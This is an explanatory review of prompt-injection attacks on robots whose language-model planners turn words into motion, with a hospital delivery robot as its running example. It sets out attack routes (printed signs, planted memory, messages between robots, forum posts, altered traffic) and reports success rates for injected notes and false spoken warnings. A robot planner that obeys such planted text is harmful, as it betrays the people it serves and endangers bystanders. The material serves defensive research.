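# Prompt-injection defence and role-based access control for robots commanded through language models

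## How does a request in plain language become robot motion?

Some robots take orders in ordinary language. For example, a nurse types or speaks a request, a large language model turns it into a series of robot actions, and the robot's control software carries them out. This spares people from learning to program robots, but the model also takes in text from signs, documents, overheard speech and sensor descriptions. Anyone who can put words into one of those sources may be able to change what the robot does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

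Defences against prompt injection draw on two bodies of work. The first is work on making language models harder to mislead. The second is access control, a much older practice in which software checks who is making a request and what that person may do. In role-based access control, an organisation assigns permissions to each role, such as nurse or technician, and people get the permissions of the role they hold.

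### From sentence to motor

*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes the classical method of commanding robots with words, which long predates language models. A programmer wrote a library of skills and gave each one a text label that the robot responded to. With a language model, a request no longer has to match one of these labels. The model can break a broad request into smaller tasks that the robot already knows how to perform, or write new control code to carry it out.

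*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) introduces its authorisation system with the example of a hospital delivery robot, and this section follows one request to that robot from words to motion. An authorised member of staff asks the robot to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may drive through the public corridor, carry that package and use its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package for another or deliver it anywhere else.

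The user enters the request through an interface, perhaps a chat window or a microphone. In the robot arm of *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), one program transcribes the user's speech and passes the text to the planning programs. A transcript does not preserve the speaker's voice, so later programs cannot tell who spoke unless the designers attach the speaker's identity separately.

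The request then goes to the planner, the language model that turns a request and observations into proposed robot actions. It also receives a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), usually a description of what the robot can do, and recent sensor information. For the delivery, it might propose driving to the pharmacy desk, finding the package, picking it up, driving to Station 101 and letting go.

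That plan is still text and must be converted into numerical commands for the motors. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) built a translation layer and used it to connect four language models to a wheeled robot, a four-legged one and a humanoid. The planner issues tool calls, which are structured requests that name one of eight functions and supply its settings. One function sends a velocity, another submits a navigation goal, and others read sensors or fetch a camera image. A validator inspects every call before it leaves the layer. On the wheeled robot, it rejected speeds above 1.0 metre per second, turns faster than 1.5 radians per second, and any call to an interface missing from an approved list. A rejected call goes back to the model with a reason, and the model has to plan again.

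An accepted navigation goal then passes to conventional software, which plans a route and issues velocity commands. A low-level controller converts these into currents for the wheel motors. The work is divided this way because a language model responds quickly enough to choose a destination but too slowly to keep the robot from hitting walls. Cardenas and colleagues measured one to three seconds for a model's response, compared with at most a tenth of a second for delivering a message to the robot.

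After each action, the sensors report the result to the planner, which can then confirm success or correct the plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) treats this feedback loop as essential to coping with the real world. The loop also brings new material from the surroundings into the planner throughout the task, long after the authorised person has finished speaking. The command channel is the whole path from a person's request to the robot's motors.

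Approving a request does not determine how the robot will move. Cardenas and colleagues gave the American idiom "shake and bake" (roughly "hurry up") to different language models controlling the same robot with the same tools and limits. One model made the robot oscillate rapidly and surge forward, while another made it sway slowly sideways.

Some recent systems remove most of the translation layer. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose coding agents a terminal on the robot's own computer, documentation and a few starter tools, and lets them write their own control programs. With Claude Opus 5, the agent completed 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench, a set of seven manipulation tasks on which programs written by human experts averaged 82.6%. It completed 28.1% on multi-step kitchen tasks from another benchmark, chosen to be unfamiliar to robot policies trained on that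 benchmark. All of these trials ran in simulation. An agent with a terminal can attempt any request that the robot's software accepts, so a validator can no longer assume that the planner has only eight functions to call. Any check has to run at a lower level of the software or restrict the terminal itself.

### Nodes and topics

ROSClaw and OpenRUA both connect to the robot through ROS 2, widely used open-source robot software. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers redesigned ROS from scratch because the original version lacked features that production robots need.

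A ROS 2 system consists of separate programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. When a node publishes a message to a topic, every node subscribed to that topic receives it. In an example from TU Delft's *ROS core concepts*, a camera node publishes images, a second node finds a ball in them and publishes its location, and a third turns the location into a steering direction. Nodes find one another automatically, which is called discovery. For exchanges that do not suit a stream of messages, ROS 2 has services, which return an answer to a request, and actions, which handle long jobs such as driving to a nurse station and report progress.

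The ROS 2 documentation describes publishing and subscribing as anonymous. Nodes connect by the name and type of a topic, so a subscriber does not need to know which program publishes the messages. An engineer can therefore replace a camera without rewriting the program that uses its images. For the same reason, a velocity message alone is not evidence that an authorised person wanted the robot to move.

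During discovery, ROSClaw also compiles a list of the robot's available topics, services and actions and inserts it into the planner's system prompt. Cardenas and colleagues add that this list "is informational, not authorization". For example, it may include a camera during a delivery for which nobody has approved recording.

### How a printed notice becomes an instruction

As the robot heads to Station 101, its camera captures a printed notice that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice could be genuine, out of date or the work of an attacker. The planner treats it as a change to the task and produces a new plan with a clear, safe route to Station 103.

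A sheet of paper can have this effect because a language model processes the system prompt, the staff member's request, the text of the notice and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers put tags around each part to mark where it came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the model's internal activity. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, to identify the tag around a passage. The training passages were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning and tagged all of it as the user's words. The probe still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% for "the model's own reasoning" and 2% for "the user",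 because their writing style outweighed the tag.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get software agents to leak private data and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts after which a model or robot does what the attacker wanted. The rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. None of these agents controlled a robot, but a robot's planner receives its input as the same kind of sequence, so there is good reason to expect the same weakness, though the percentages may differ.

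*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this sort of failure back to the buffer overflows of the 1990s, in which an attacker's data spilled into memory that controlled the program, and to SQL injection, in which a user's text became part of a database command. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately. This works because SQL has a formal grammar and the database can distinguish commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to wait for an equivalent fix that may never exist.

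### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model departs from its authorised task. It is direct when the attacker types or speaks the instructions to the model as a command, and indirect when the attacker hides them in other content, as with the notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead classifies injection by who carries it out. Direct injection comes from the system's primary user, while indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the user. This distinction is less clear for robots in public places, because a visitor who stops the delivery robot in the corridor and orders it elsewhere is using the command interface without being the primary user. Classifying attacks by route makes this a direct injection and leaves the question of the visitor's permission for later.

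A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. NIST counts jailbreaks among direct attacks, while Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", considers them a separate problem. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as chatbots embarrassing their makers. The hospital example supports his view. No safety training would teach a model to refuse an ordinary errand like carrying a package to Station 103, so a planner that resisted every jailbreak could still follow the notice. An attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection if the injected instructions ask for something the model should refuse.

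Jailbreaking a robot takes more than jailbreaking a chatbot because, as Huang and colleagues explain, the model's output must also be a valid series of commands for that particular machine. They note that many methods borrowed from chatbots fail because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call nonexistent functions. An attack that redirects a delivery seldom has this problem, since it uses the same navigation function as the delivery the hospital wanted.

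### The confused deputy

Whoever wrote the notice has no authority over the robot, but the robot accepts the planner's proposals, so the writer can use the notice to direct the robot through the planner. The planner is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

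Every part had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He favoured capabilities, objects that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would then have written debugging output only where the user had supplied permission.

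Tymshare's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they cannot reliably separate the words of the different parties in their input. On that view, designers should assume that the planner will sometimes follow the wrong party, and limit the consequences.

### Three separate questions

For any proposed action, it helps to ask who sent the command, whether that sender is allowed to request it, and whether the action is physically safe. Authentication answers the first question and authorisation answers the second. Each answer can change without changing the others, as variations on the delivery show.

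| Situation | Sender established? | Action authorised? | Physically safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authorised staff member sends the package to Station 101; the corridor is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same delivery, but a patient steps in front of the robot | Yes | Yes | No, until the path clears |
| A logged-in technician whose role covers only maintenance orders a medicine delivery | Yes | No | Yes |
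| The printed notice redirects the package to Station 103 | No | No | Yes |

Whether a command is safe depends on circumstances. Huang and colleagues point out that moving forward may be harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Whether a command is authorised also depends on the mission, the structured task that a person approved. In the notation of Chepuri and Srivastava, a safety policy S(s, a) returns 1 if a proposed action a is safe in the robot's state s. The action is authorised if it belongs to Π<sub>M</sub>(s, t), the set of actions that mission M permits in that state at time t. Because the safety policy does not include M, no collision check, however good, can determine that Station 103 is the wrong place.

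Cardenas and colleagues, for example, put navigation goals on their wheeled robot's approved list as a category but did not specify permitted destinations, so a goal at Station 103 would have passed as readily as one at Station 101.

The robot also shouldn't refuse every change of plan, because Station 101 may really have closed. It can stop and ask the operator, or accept a new instruction from someone authorized to give one. Until then, it should treat the notice as information about the corridor and keep its original destination.

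A defence can sit at any of these places along the command channel:

- in the planner's prompt or training, which can mark some text as material to use without obeying;
- in a filter or a second model that inspects what enters or leaves the planner;
- at the point of login, where the system authenticates the sender and applies the permissions of that person's role;
- in the session, a bounded period during which the robot accepts commands under one authenticated identity, or in a lease, a short-lived, revocable permission for one specified action;
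- at a gate, a program outside the planner that accepts or rejects each proposed action, for instance by comparing it with the mission;
- in physical safety checks, before dispatch (the moment an approved action goes to the robot's controller) and while the robot moves;
- in the robot's network, where security settings can restrict which nodes may publish commands.

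## How can untrusted instructions reach the language model?

The planner's prompt combines text from several sources, and anyone who can write to one of them can insert instructions. An attacker needs a password or access to the network to use some of these sources, but can use others just by showing the robot text on a sheet of paper.

### Where trust boundaries lie

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, traced these routes through a model of a ground robot whose planner runs on another company's cloud servers. An edge server, a computer that the robot's operator controls, builds the prompt, sends it to the cloud and converts the returned plan into commands. The researchers drew two trust boundaries, lines where assumptions about who controls the data change. One encloses the edge server and the other encloses the robot. The user, the cloud model and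 the surroundings all lie outside. Data crosses the boundaries in six places:

- requests arrive from the user, and status reports go back;
- prompts leave for the cloud model, and plans return;
- video arrives from a camera mounted in the building;
- outside services, such as map or weather providers, send information to the edge server or directly to the cloud model;
- commands travel to the robot over a wireless link, and sensor data comes back;
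- the robot senses its surroundings and acts on them.

At each crossing, the researchers worked through STRIDE, a standard checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They then traced three attacks through to unsafe motion, one starting from a typed instruction, one from text in view of the building's camera, and one from a planted entry in an outside service. Nothing in the modelled system stops these attacks, because no program independently checks what a plan would do. The user interface checks only the form of a request, and the program that dispatches commands checks only the form of a plan. This is a design analysis without trials, so it can identify openings but not estimate how often an attack would succeed.

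The routes differ mainly in the access they require and the part of the prompt they reach.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Where the text joins the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Typed or spoken command | An account, a stolen login or a place within earshot | The user's task |
| Sign or label | A spot in the camera's view | The image, or a description of it |
| Retrieved document | Control of a source that the system consults | Background information, sometimes added inside the cloud service |
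| Stored memory | One earlier success by another route | The history added to later prompts |
| Message from another robot | Control of what one robot receives or reports | A shared prompt or shared memory |
| Public post | Permission to post | The text from which a model extracts a command |
| Altered traffic | A position on the link between two components | Whichever part the altered message supplies |

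Researchers have studied some of these routes much more than others. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 records of attacks by where the attacker first gained control, and a record could count in several categories. Fifteen involved user instructions and ten involved signs or other meaningful objects in the surroundings. Only six involved networks and outside services, four involved communication between robots, and two involved memory or retrieved text. These counts show how much each route has been studied, not how dangerous it is, and they mean the evidence on several routes is thin.

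### Typed and spoken commands

In a direct injection, the attacker's words enter the part of the prompt reserved for the planner's task. At the hospital, the attacker could be someone at an unlocked terminal or, if the robot has a microphone, anyone in the corridor.

Untrusted instructions can reach the model even when users must log in. The threat model of Nagaraja and colleagues includes the "unwitting user", an authorised person who submits harmful instructions without realising it. A nurse who pastes a forwarded message into the chat window would be one example. The system would correctly identify the nurse, but someone else would have written the instructions.

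*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) compares the effect of placing an attacker's orders in a robot's task with that of placing the same orders among its observations. The experiments used LLaMAR, a research system for controlling household robots, with GPT-4o-mini in a simulated kitchen. The robot had to put food in the fridge, while the attacker's orders were to break a mug and an egg. The score was the share of the attacker's actions that the robot completed, which gives partial credit, unlike the usual attack success rate.

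An order with no pretext scored 50% when placed in the task and 20% when placed among the observations. With three more persuasive framings, the two positions scored within ten percentage points of each other. When the attacker wanted four dependent actions, ending with a knife shut inside a microwave, those three framings averaged 45% in the task and 15% among the observations. Each condition had only five runs, so these figures are rough.

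The researchers attribute the gap to LLaMAR's module for dividing a task into subtasks. When the planted text is in the task, this module can add the attacker's steps to its list of subtasks. The researchers write that observations do not reach the module, but in their later experiments it turned a planted observation into subtasks, so their explanation is incomplete.

In 10 of the 80 single-robot attack runs, the robot completed both its own task and the attacker's. A supervisor who checked only that the food had reached the fridge would have missed the attack.

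### Signs and labels in view of a camera

An attacker can reach the model through the robot's camera just by leaving text where the robot will see it. Liu and colleagues' survey separates such attacks from those that corrupt the camera's signal. With a misleading sign, the camera works properly and the model reads the words correctly, so improving the robot's vision will not help. Attackers can also plant content through other sensors. The survey lists RIPA, an attack on ROS 2 robots through camera text, transcribed speech and range-sensor data.

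*CHAI* ("Command Hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs against two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The attacker can show the robot a sign but cannot touch the robot or alter its camera feed. An automated search designed each sign using one set of images, and the researchers then tested the sign on images the search had not used.

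Three tasks used simulated or recorded scenes: choosing a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, identifying a police car from the air, and deciding what a car should do at a crossing. For the fourth, the researchers printed signs and placed them near a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle in its path. The table shows how often the model chose what the attacker wanted, with and without the sign.

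| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rooftop | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving at a crossing | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

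In the driving task, InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without a sign, so the attack increased how often it did so by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made that choice without a sign and was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues suggest is because it reads text better. The real-vehicle figures count the model's decisions on photographs taken by the vehicle's camera under varied lighting and positions. In complete simulated flights, the drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

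GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one case it described the obstacle, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

CHAI assumes the attacker knows the robot's general task and system prompt, and can query the model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) argues that outsiders often cannot see or control what a user has asked, which makes many text-in-image attacks harder in practice. CHAI's assumptions are more realistic for a widely sold product with public documentation than for a hospital's private system.

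Cruder attacks also work, though less often. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*) tested short printed notes written without automated search. The researchers photographed a robot arm's workspace containing plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note. They gave a model the photograph and a sorting command, and it returned a plan, which the arm did not carry out. The attack succeeded if the plan named the item and basket that the note's writer wanted.

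The team tried 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting, with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. The greeting never changed a plan. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

Samarakoon and colleagues split these rates into two parts. A model has to take notice of the note, and then it has to comply:

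P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions note)

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies after mentioning it | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The models mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. Gemini noticed notes more often than GPT-4o but dismissed more of them, while Qwen did better on both counts.

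The overall rates also average over types of note that differed widely in effectiveness. Notes that merely labelled a place never worked. Notes written as system, operator or safety messages succeeded 57% to 80% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and 6% to 13% of the time against Qwen. The hospital notice about Station 101 resembles this stronger group, since it appears to come from someone entitled to close the station. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator gave a more explicit command, stating a rule that the note could overwrite. With such commands, they succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o, 38% with Gemini and 6% with Qwen.

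The researchers also tried three defences. A warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Asking the same model, in a separate call, to check the plan against the original command reduced it to 4.1% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Gemini. Both measures reduced Qwen's rate to zero. Software that covered all visible text before the model saw the image stopped every attack on every model. Covering text doesn't interfere with sorting plastic fruit, but it would prevent a robot that carries medicine from reading the labels it needs.

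Burbano and colleagues similarly object to banning all outside instructions. A household robot can have a fixed list of people to obey, but a vehicle on a public road may need to obey a sign held up by a road worker it has never encountered. Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their percentages may not apply to newer planners.

### Retrieved documents and stored memory

A planner may also consult outside sources, such as a site map, a weather service or a database of building rules. To inject instructions this way, an attacker needs control of the source or permission to edit it. In the threat model of Nagaraja and colleagues, either the edge server or the cloud model can fetch the material. If the edge server fetches it, the operator's own software can inspect the text before adding it to the prompt. If the cloud model fetches it while working on a plan, the exchange happens inside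 the provider's systems, and the edge server receives a finished plan with no record that the model consulted anything.

A false entry that relaxes a safety rule could change the plan without appearing in any record the hospital keeps. A misled model might also send details of the mission to an outside service that the attacker controls.

Stored memory makes such attacks last. Many systems save the state of a task, summaries of past work or successful plans, and add them to later prompts. If planted text is saved too, the software will keep retrieving it after the attacker and the sign are gone. Liu and colleagues warn in the survey that automatic summaries could preserve the planted claim as if it were the robot's own experience.

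One of the two attacks found on this route altered a few of the worked examples in a planner's prompt. The planner then produced defective programs under particular conditions, although the model itself was unchanged.

### Messages from other robots

Suppose a second hospital robot reads the notice and records in a shared log that Station 101 has closed. The delivery robot never sees the notice but receives the same claim from the other robot, so the attacker needs to reach only one of them.

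In the main experiments of *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja and colleagues planted text in one robot's observations and checked whether its teammates carried out any of the attacker's actions. The experiments used LLaMAR, which controls its robots centrally. One module lists subtasks, another chooses every robot's next action, and another judges which subtasks are complete. By default, the action module makes a single model call containing all the robots' observations in the fixed order Alice, Bob, Charlie.

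With two robots, text in Alice's observations led Bob to perform such actions in all five runs. Text in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, planting the text with Alice affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, while planting it with Charlie affected neither Alice nor Bob. The attack spread only to robots listed later in the prompt.

The researchers attribute this to the order in which the model handles the robots. They say the model has already read the text in Alice's observations when it chooses Bob's action, but reads the text in Bob's observations too late for it to influence Alice's. This cannot be quite right if the model chooses both actions in a single call, because it receives the entire prompt before it writes the first action.

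The study's counts suggest instead that the model tended to assign the attacker's actions to robots further down the list. When only Alice's observations contained the text, Bob averaged 2.0 of the attacker's actions per run and Alice 0.6. When both robots' observations contained it, Bob averaged 7.2 and Alice 2.4. The study never swapped the robots' positions, so it cannot fully separate the effect of order from other differences between them. Its advice to list robots that handle untrusted input last is therefore sensible but unproven.

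This delegation also makes an attack harder to trace. Alice continued with useful work while Bob, whose own observations were clean, caused the damage. The team completed both the real task and the attacker's goal in 13 of the 30 multi-robot attack runs in this phase.

The researchers next gave each robot a separate call to the action module, containing only that robot's observations, and repeated the test with text planted in Alice's observations. Bob carried out the attacker's actions in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. Separate calls also protected both teammates in a group of three. But Alice still followed the text in her own observations, and the team completed half of the attacker's actions, down from 90%.

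The robots still shared a task description, a list of subtasks and a memory. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the attacker's goal appeared in Bob's subtasks, but the model followed the original task description. The team then tried 12 more elaborate attacks, and 11 of them produced no harmful action by Bob.

The remaining attack used shared memory to present the harmful act as part of Bob's existing job. The planted claim entered the memory in all five runs, appeared in the model's stated reasons for Bob's actions in four, and led to a harmful act in one. In that run, Bob finished its task at step 13 and broke the egg at step 26, when it had no other work.

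Ending the session as soon as the task is complete might close this gap. Giving each robot its own memory would remove the route, but the robots could no longer share what they had learned about the kitchen. The researchers tested neither measure. All their runs used one model and one simulated kitchen. They also inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so attacks using real signs would probably succeed less often.

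### Public posts

Some robots take commands from public posts by design. *AgentRob* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) connects an online forum to two commercial Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. A program checks for new posts every 30 seconds by default. When a post mentions the robot's tag, a language model extracts the command and passes it to a vision-language model, which calls functions for actions such as walking or taking a picture. The program then posts a report of what the robot did.

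AgentRob's prototype checks whether a forum post is addressed to the robot, but not whether its author has permission to command the robot. A forum login can identify the account that wrote the post, and the program can retrieve the poster's details, but the published procedure tests only for the robot's tag and whether the program has already handled the thread. An attacker therefore needs only an account that can post on the monitored board.

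Automated participants in AgentRob label their posts with an identifier, which helps readers recognise them and stops the programs from answering one another in a loop. But the label is only text at the top of a post, and AgentRob's design includes no signature or other proof of who wrote the post.

Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and propose giving robot permissions to particular forum roles, using a second model to reject dangerous commands, and limiting how often an account can send commands. They had built none of these defences when they described the prototype, and they report no attack trials. A list of approved accounts would keep strangers from commanding the robot directly, but if an approved operator pasted a stranger's words into a post, the language model would extract commands from those too.

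### Traffic altered in transit

An attacker on the network can reach the model without an account or a physical sign. In the threat model of Nagaraja and colleagues, someone who can intercept a connection may change the user's request on its way to the edge server or the completed prompt on its way to the cloud. The same attacker could alter video from the building's camera or sensor data from the robot, which the edge server turns into a description for the planner. An attacker with prolonged physical access could also fit a device between the robot's camera and its computer to falsify images before any software on the robot could check them.

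An attacker can also change the robot's status reports. The operator may then see a normal delivery while the robot does something else, and will have no reason to press stop. An attacker who can change the returned plan or the commands to the robot doesn't need to deceive the planner. Flaws in radio links, cloud services or configuration pages can make such changes possible.

After an incident, it may be difficult to tell which of these routes was used. No component in the modelled system keeps a log that would reveal tampering, and the outside camera does not sign its images. If a package arrived at Station 103, the hospital might not be able to determine whether a staff member had sent it there, the planner had followed a notice, or someone had changed the message on the way.

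## Can the model be told to ignore planted commands?

Adding a warning to the planner's prompt is the easiest defence to try, because developers do not have to change the robot or retrain the model. Defences inside the prompt take three common forms. A security instruction is a warning to the model that some of its input may come from an attacker. A structured prompt labels each kind of input to separate the user's words from the developer's. With self-judgement, the model decides whether an input is an attack before it proposes an action.

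### Secure prompting on a mobile robot

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined all three in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*. Their simulated robot, controlled by GPT-4o, had to find a red can in a room with obstacles. At each step the model received the operator's instruction, a camera image and a map from the robot's lidar (a laser range sensor), each under a label. In the security instruction, the researchers warned the model that the operator's words might come from an attacker and told it to set priorities if those words conflicted with its task. The model then described its input and marked it as an attack or not. The researchers expected better answers if it also wrote out its reasoning, because a language model bases each word on the words before it.

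The team replaced between 30% and 100% of the operator's instructions with hostile ones. Some were plainly harmful, such as orders to hit a wall. Others, known as goal hijacking, sounded reasonable but steered the robot away from the can. Without the defence, GPT-4o flagged no goal hijacking. With it, recall (the share of attacks flagged) ranged from 13% to 54%. For plainly harmful orders, recall rose only from 19–33% to 21–40%.

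The study's headline result is an "overall improvement" of 30.8%. This doesn't mean that 30.8% fewer attacks succeeded. The researchers calculated the relative change in six measures, giving more weight to trials with more attacks. Three describe detection: precision (the share of alarms that were correct), recall, and a score that combines them. The others are a mission score, the amount of text processed and the response time, with increases in the last two counted as costs:

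½ × [(51.9 + 28.1 + 31.4) / 3 + (99.9 − 2.9 − 23.9) / 3] ≈ 30.8

None of these measures counts how often the robot carried out a hostile order. The mission score gives 1 for reaching the can, up to 0.6 for running out of time and up to 0.3 for a crash, and failed trials score higher if they lasted more steps. The formula divides by the undefended result, which was zero for detecting goal hijacking, and the researchers don't explain how they handled the division by zero.

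Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, put the same warning into a larger system. A database records the robot's position, past commands, obstacles and failures. A separate program checks each proposed move against the lidar readings and rejects it if the robot would end too close to an obstacle. The 2024 robot had simpler versions of both, but the 2025 study counts them as part of the defence and compares a robot that has the full defence with one that has none of it, so the results can't show how much the warning contributed.

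In one set of simulations, half the instructions were plainly harmful. With the defence, the detection rate rose from 19% to 53% in an empty room and from 2% to 44% among moving obstacles. The undefended robot never finished the task in rooms with only stationary or only moving obstacles, so some of the defended robot's advantage probably came from the collision check. The researchers report a 325% improvement for these tests. This is again an average of relative changes, which become very large when the starting values are close to zero.

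They report 30.8% again for a second set, which used the same two kinds of attack in a fixed room. They also ran a smaller version on a real Pioneer robot, which had to find a recycling bin among foam blocks. The table shows each result without and with the defence.

| Attack | Recall, simulation | Mission score, simulation | Mission score, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful order | 25% → 30% | 0.22 → 0.50 | 0.36 → 0.50 |
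| Goal hijacking | 0% → 32% | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.32 |

The simulated robot scored 0.50 with no attack, so the defence restored its performance against plainly harmful orders but not against goal hijacking. The real trials support the same conclusion, though they used only one room layout. Even with the defence, the model failed to flag about 70% of attacks. It may have ignored some without flagging them, but an operator relying on the alarm wouldn't know.

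Self-judgement is also limited because the model can compare an instruction with its task but can't tell from its input who sent it. If a real operator decided that the robot should avoid the can after all, that order would look exactly like goal hijacking.

### False warnings and real hazards

Some planted messages are harder to rule out, because a robot should often stop when a stranger shouts a warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies attackers who exploit this by getting a false warning of a few words into the transcript of what the robot hears, for example through a hidden loudspeaker. The model treats it as a real alert, and the robot stops work. This is a denial-of-service attack because it makes the robot unavailable, and it is "semantic" because it works through the meaning of the words.

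The researchers simulated a household robot. At each decision, a vision-language model received a generated picture of a room, a transcript, the conversation so far and a task. It then chose one of about 25 actions. The researchers tested four models with 15 warnings, some of them orders to stop and others reports of hazards. They used seven system prompts, an ordinary one with no defence and six that each added a policy on spoken warnings.

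A warning could disrupt the robot by causing a hard stop, making it raise a false alarm with a person, or making it keep acknowledging the warning instead of working. The table covers the five most effective warnings. Each cell gives the percentage of trials with a hard stop, followed by the percentage with any disruption.

| Policy in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
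|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Distrust all audio | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |
| Obey only a registered voice | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Require three signals in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |
| Check the warning against the camera | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Slow down and ask, but don't stop | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
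| Reason through four checks first | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |

Distrusting all audio cut hard stops from an average of 67.6% to 11.7%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano to only 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal give no matching figure for the undefended prompt, so the size of the drop in responses to genuine hazards is unclear. Even so, having fewer false stops does not justify ignoring more than nine in ten real hazards.

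A false warning can use the same words as a real one, so a rule based only on wording will suppress both. The camera can show whether some warnings are true. Across tests with a single warning, a false report of a spill caused a hard stop in 2.4% of trials, while a report of an overheating motor, which no camera could check, caused one in 10.9%. But InternVL stopped more often with the camera-checking policy than with no policy.

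Telling Qwen to distrust audio mostly replaced stops with acknowledgements. Instead of doing the task, Qwen would use its turn to write that it was ignoring the warning. Qwen's disruption rate was 98%, but Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of that to the attack, because Qwen also stalled in many trials without an attack.

Requiring three signals produced the fewest hard stops, but an attacker can send three warnings. In separate tests, using three different warnings instead of one raised the stop rate from 74.2% to 98.3% of trials for Gemini and from 38.3% to 79.2% for InternVL. Playing the same warning three times made InternVL stop less often than playing it once. In their written reasoning, the models often treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, which is sensible when the warnings come from separate sensors, but here one attacker supplied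 them all.

Results were worse in longer conversations. Over four turns, the undefended prompt led to hard stops on 87.0% of attacked turns with Qwen and 78.2% with InternVL. Telling the models to distrust audio reduced these rates to 1.2% and 16.5%, but the attack still disrupted more than 70% of turns on both models.

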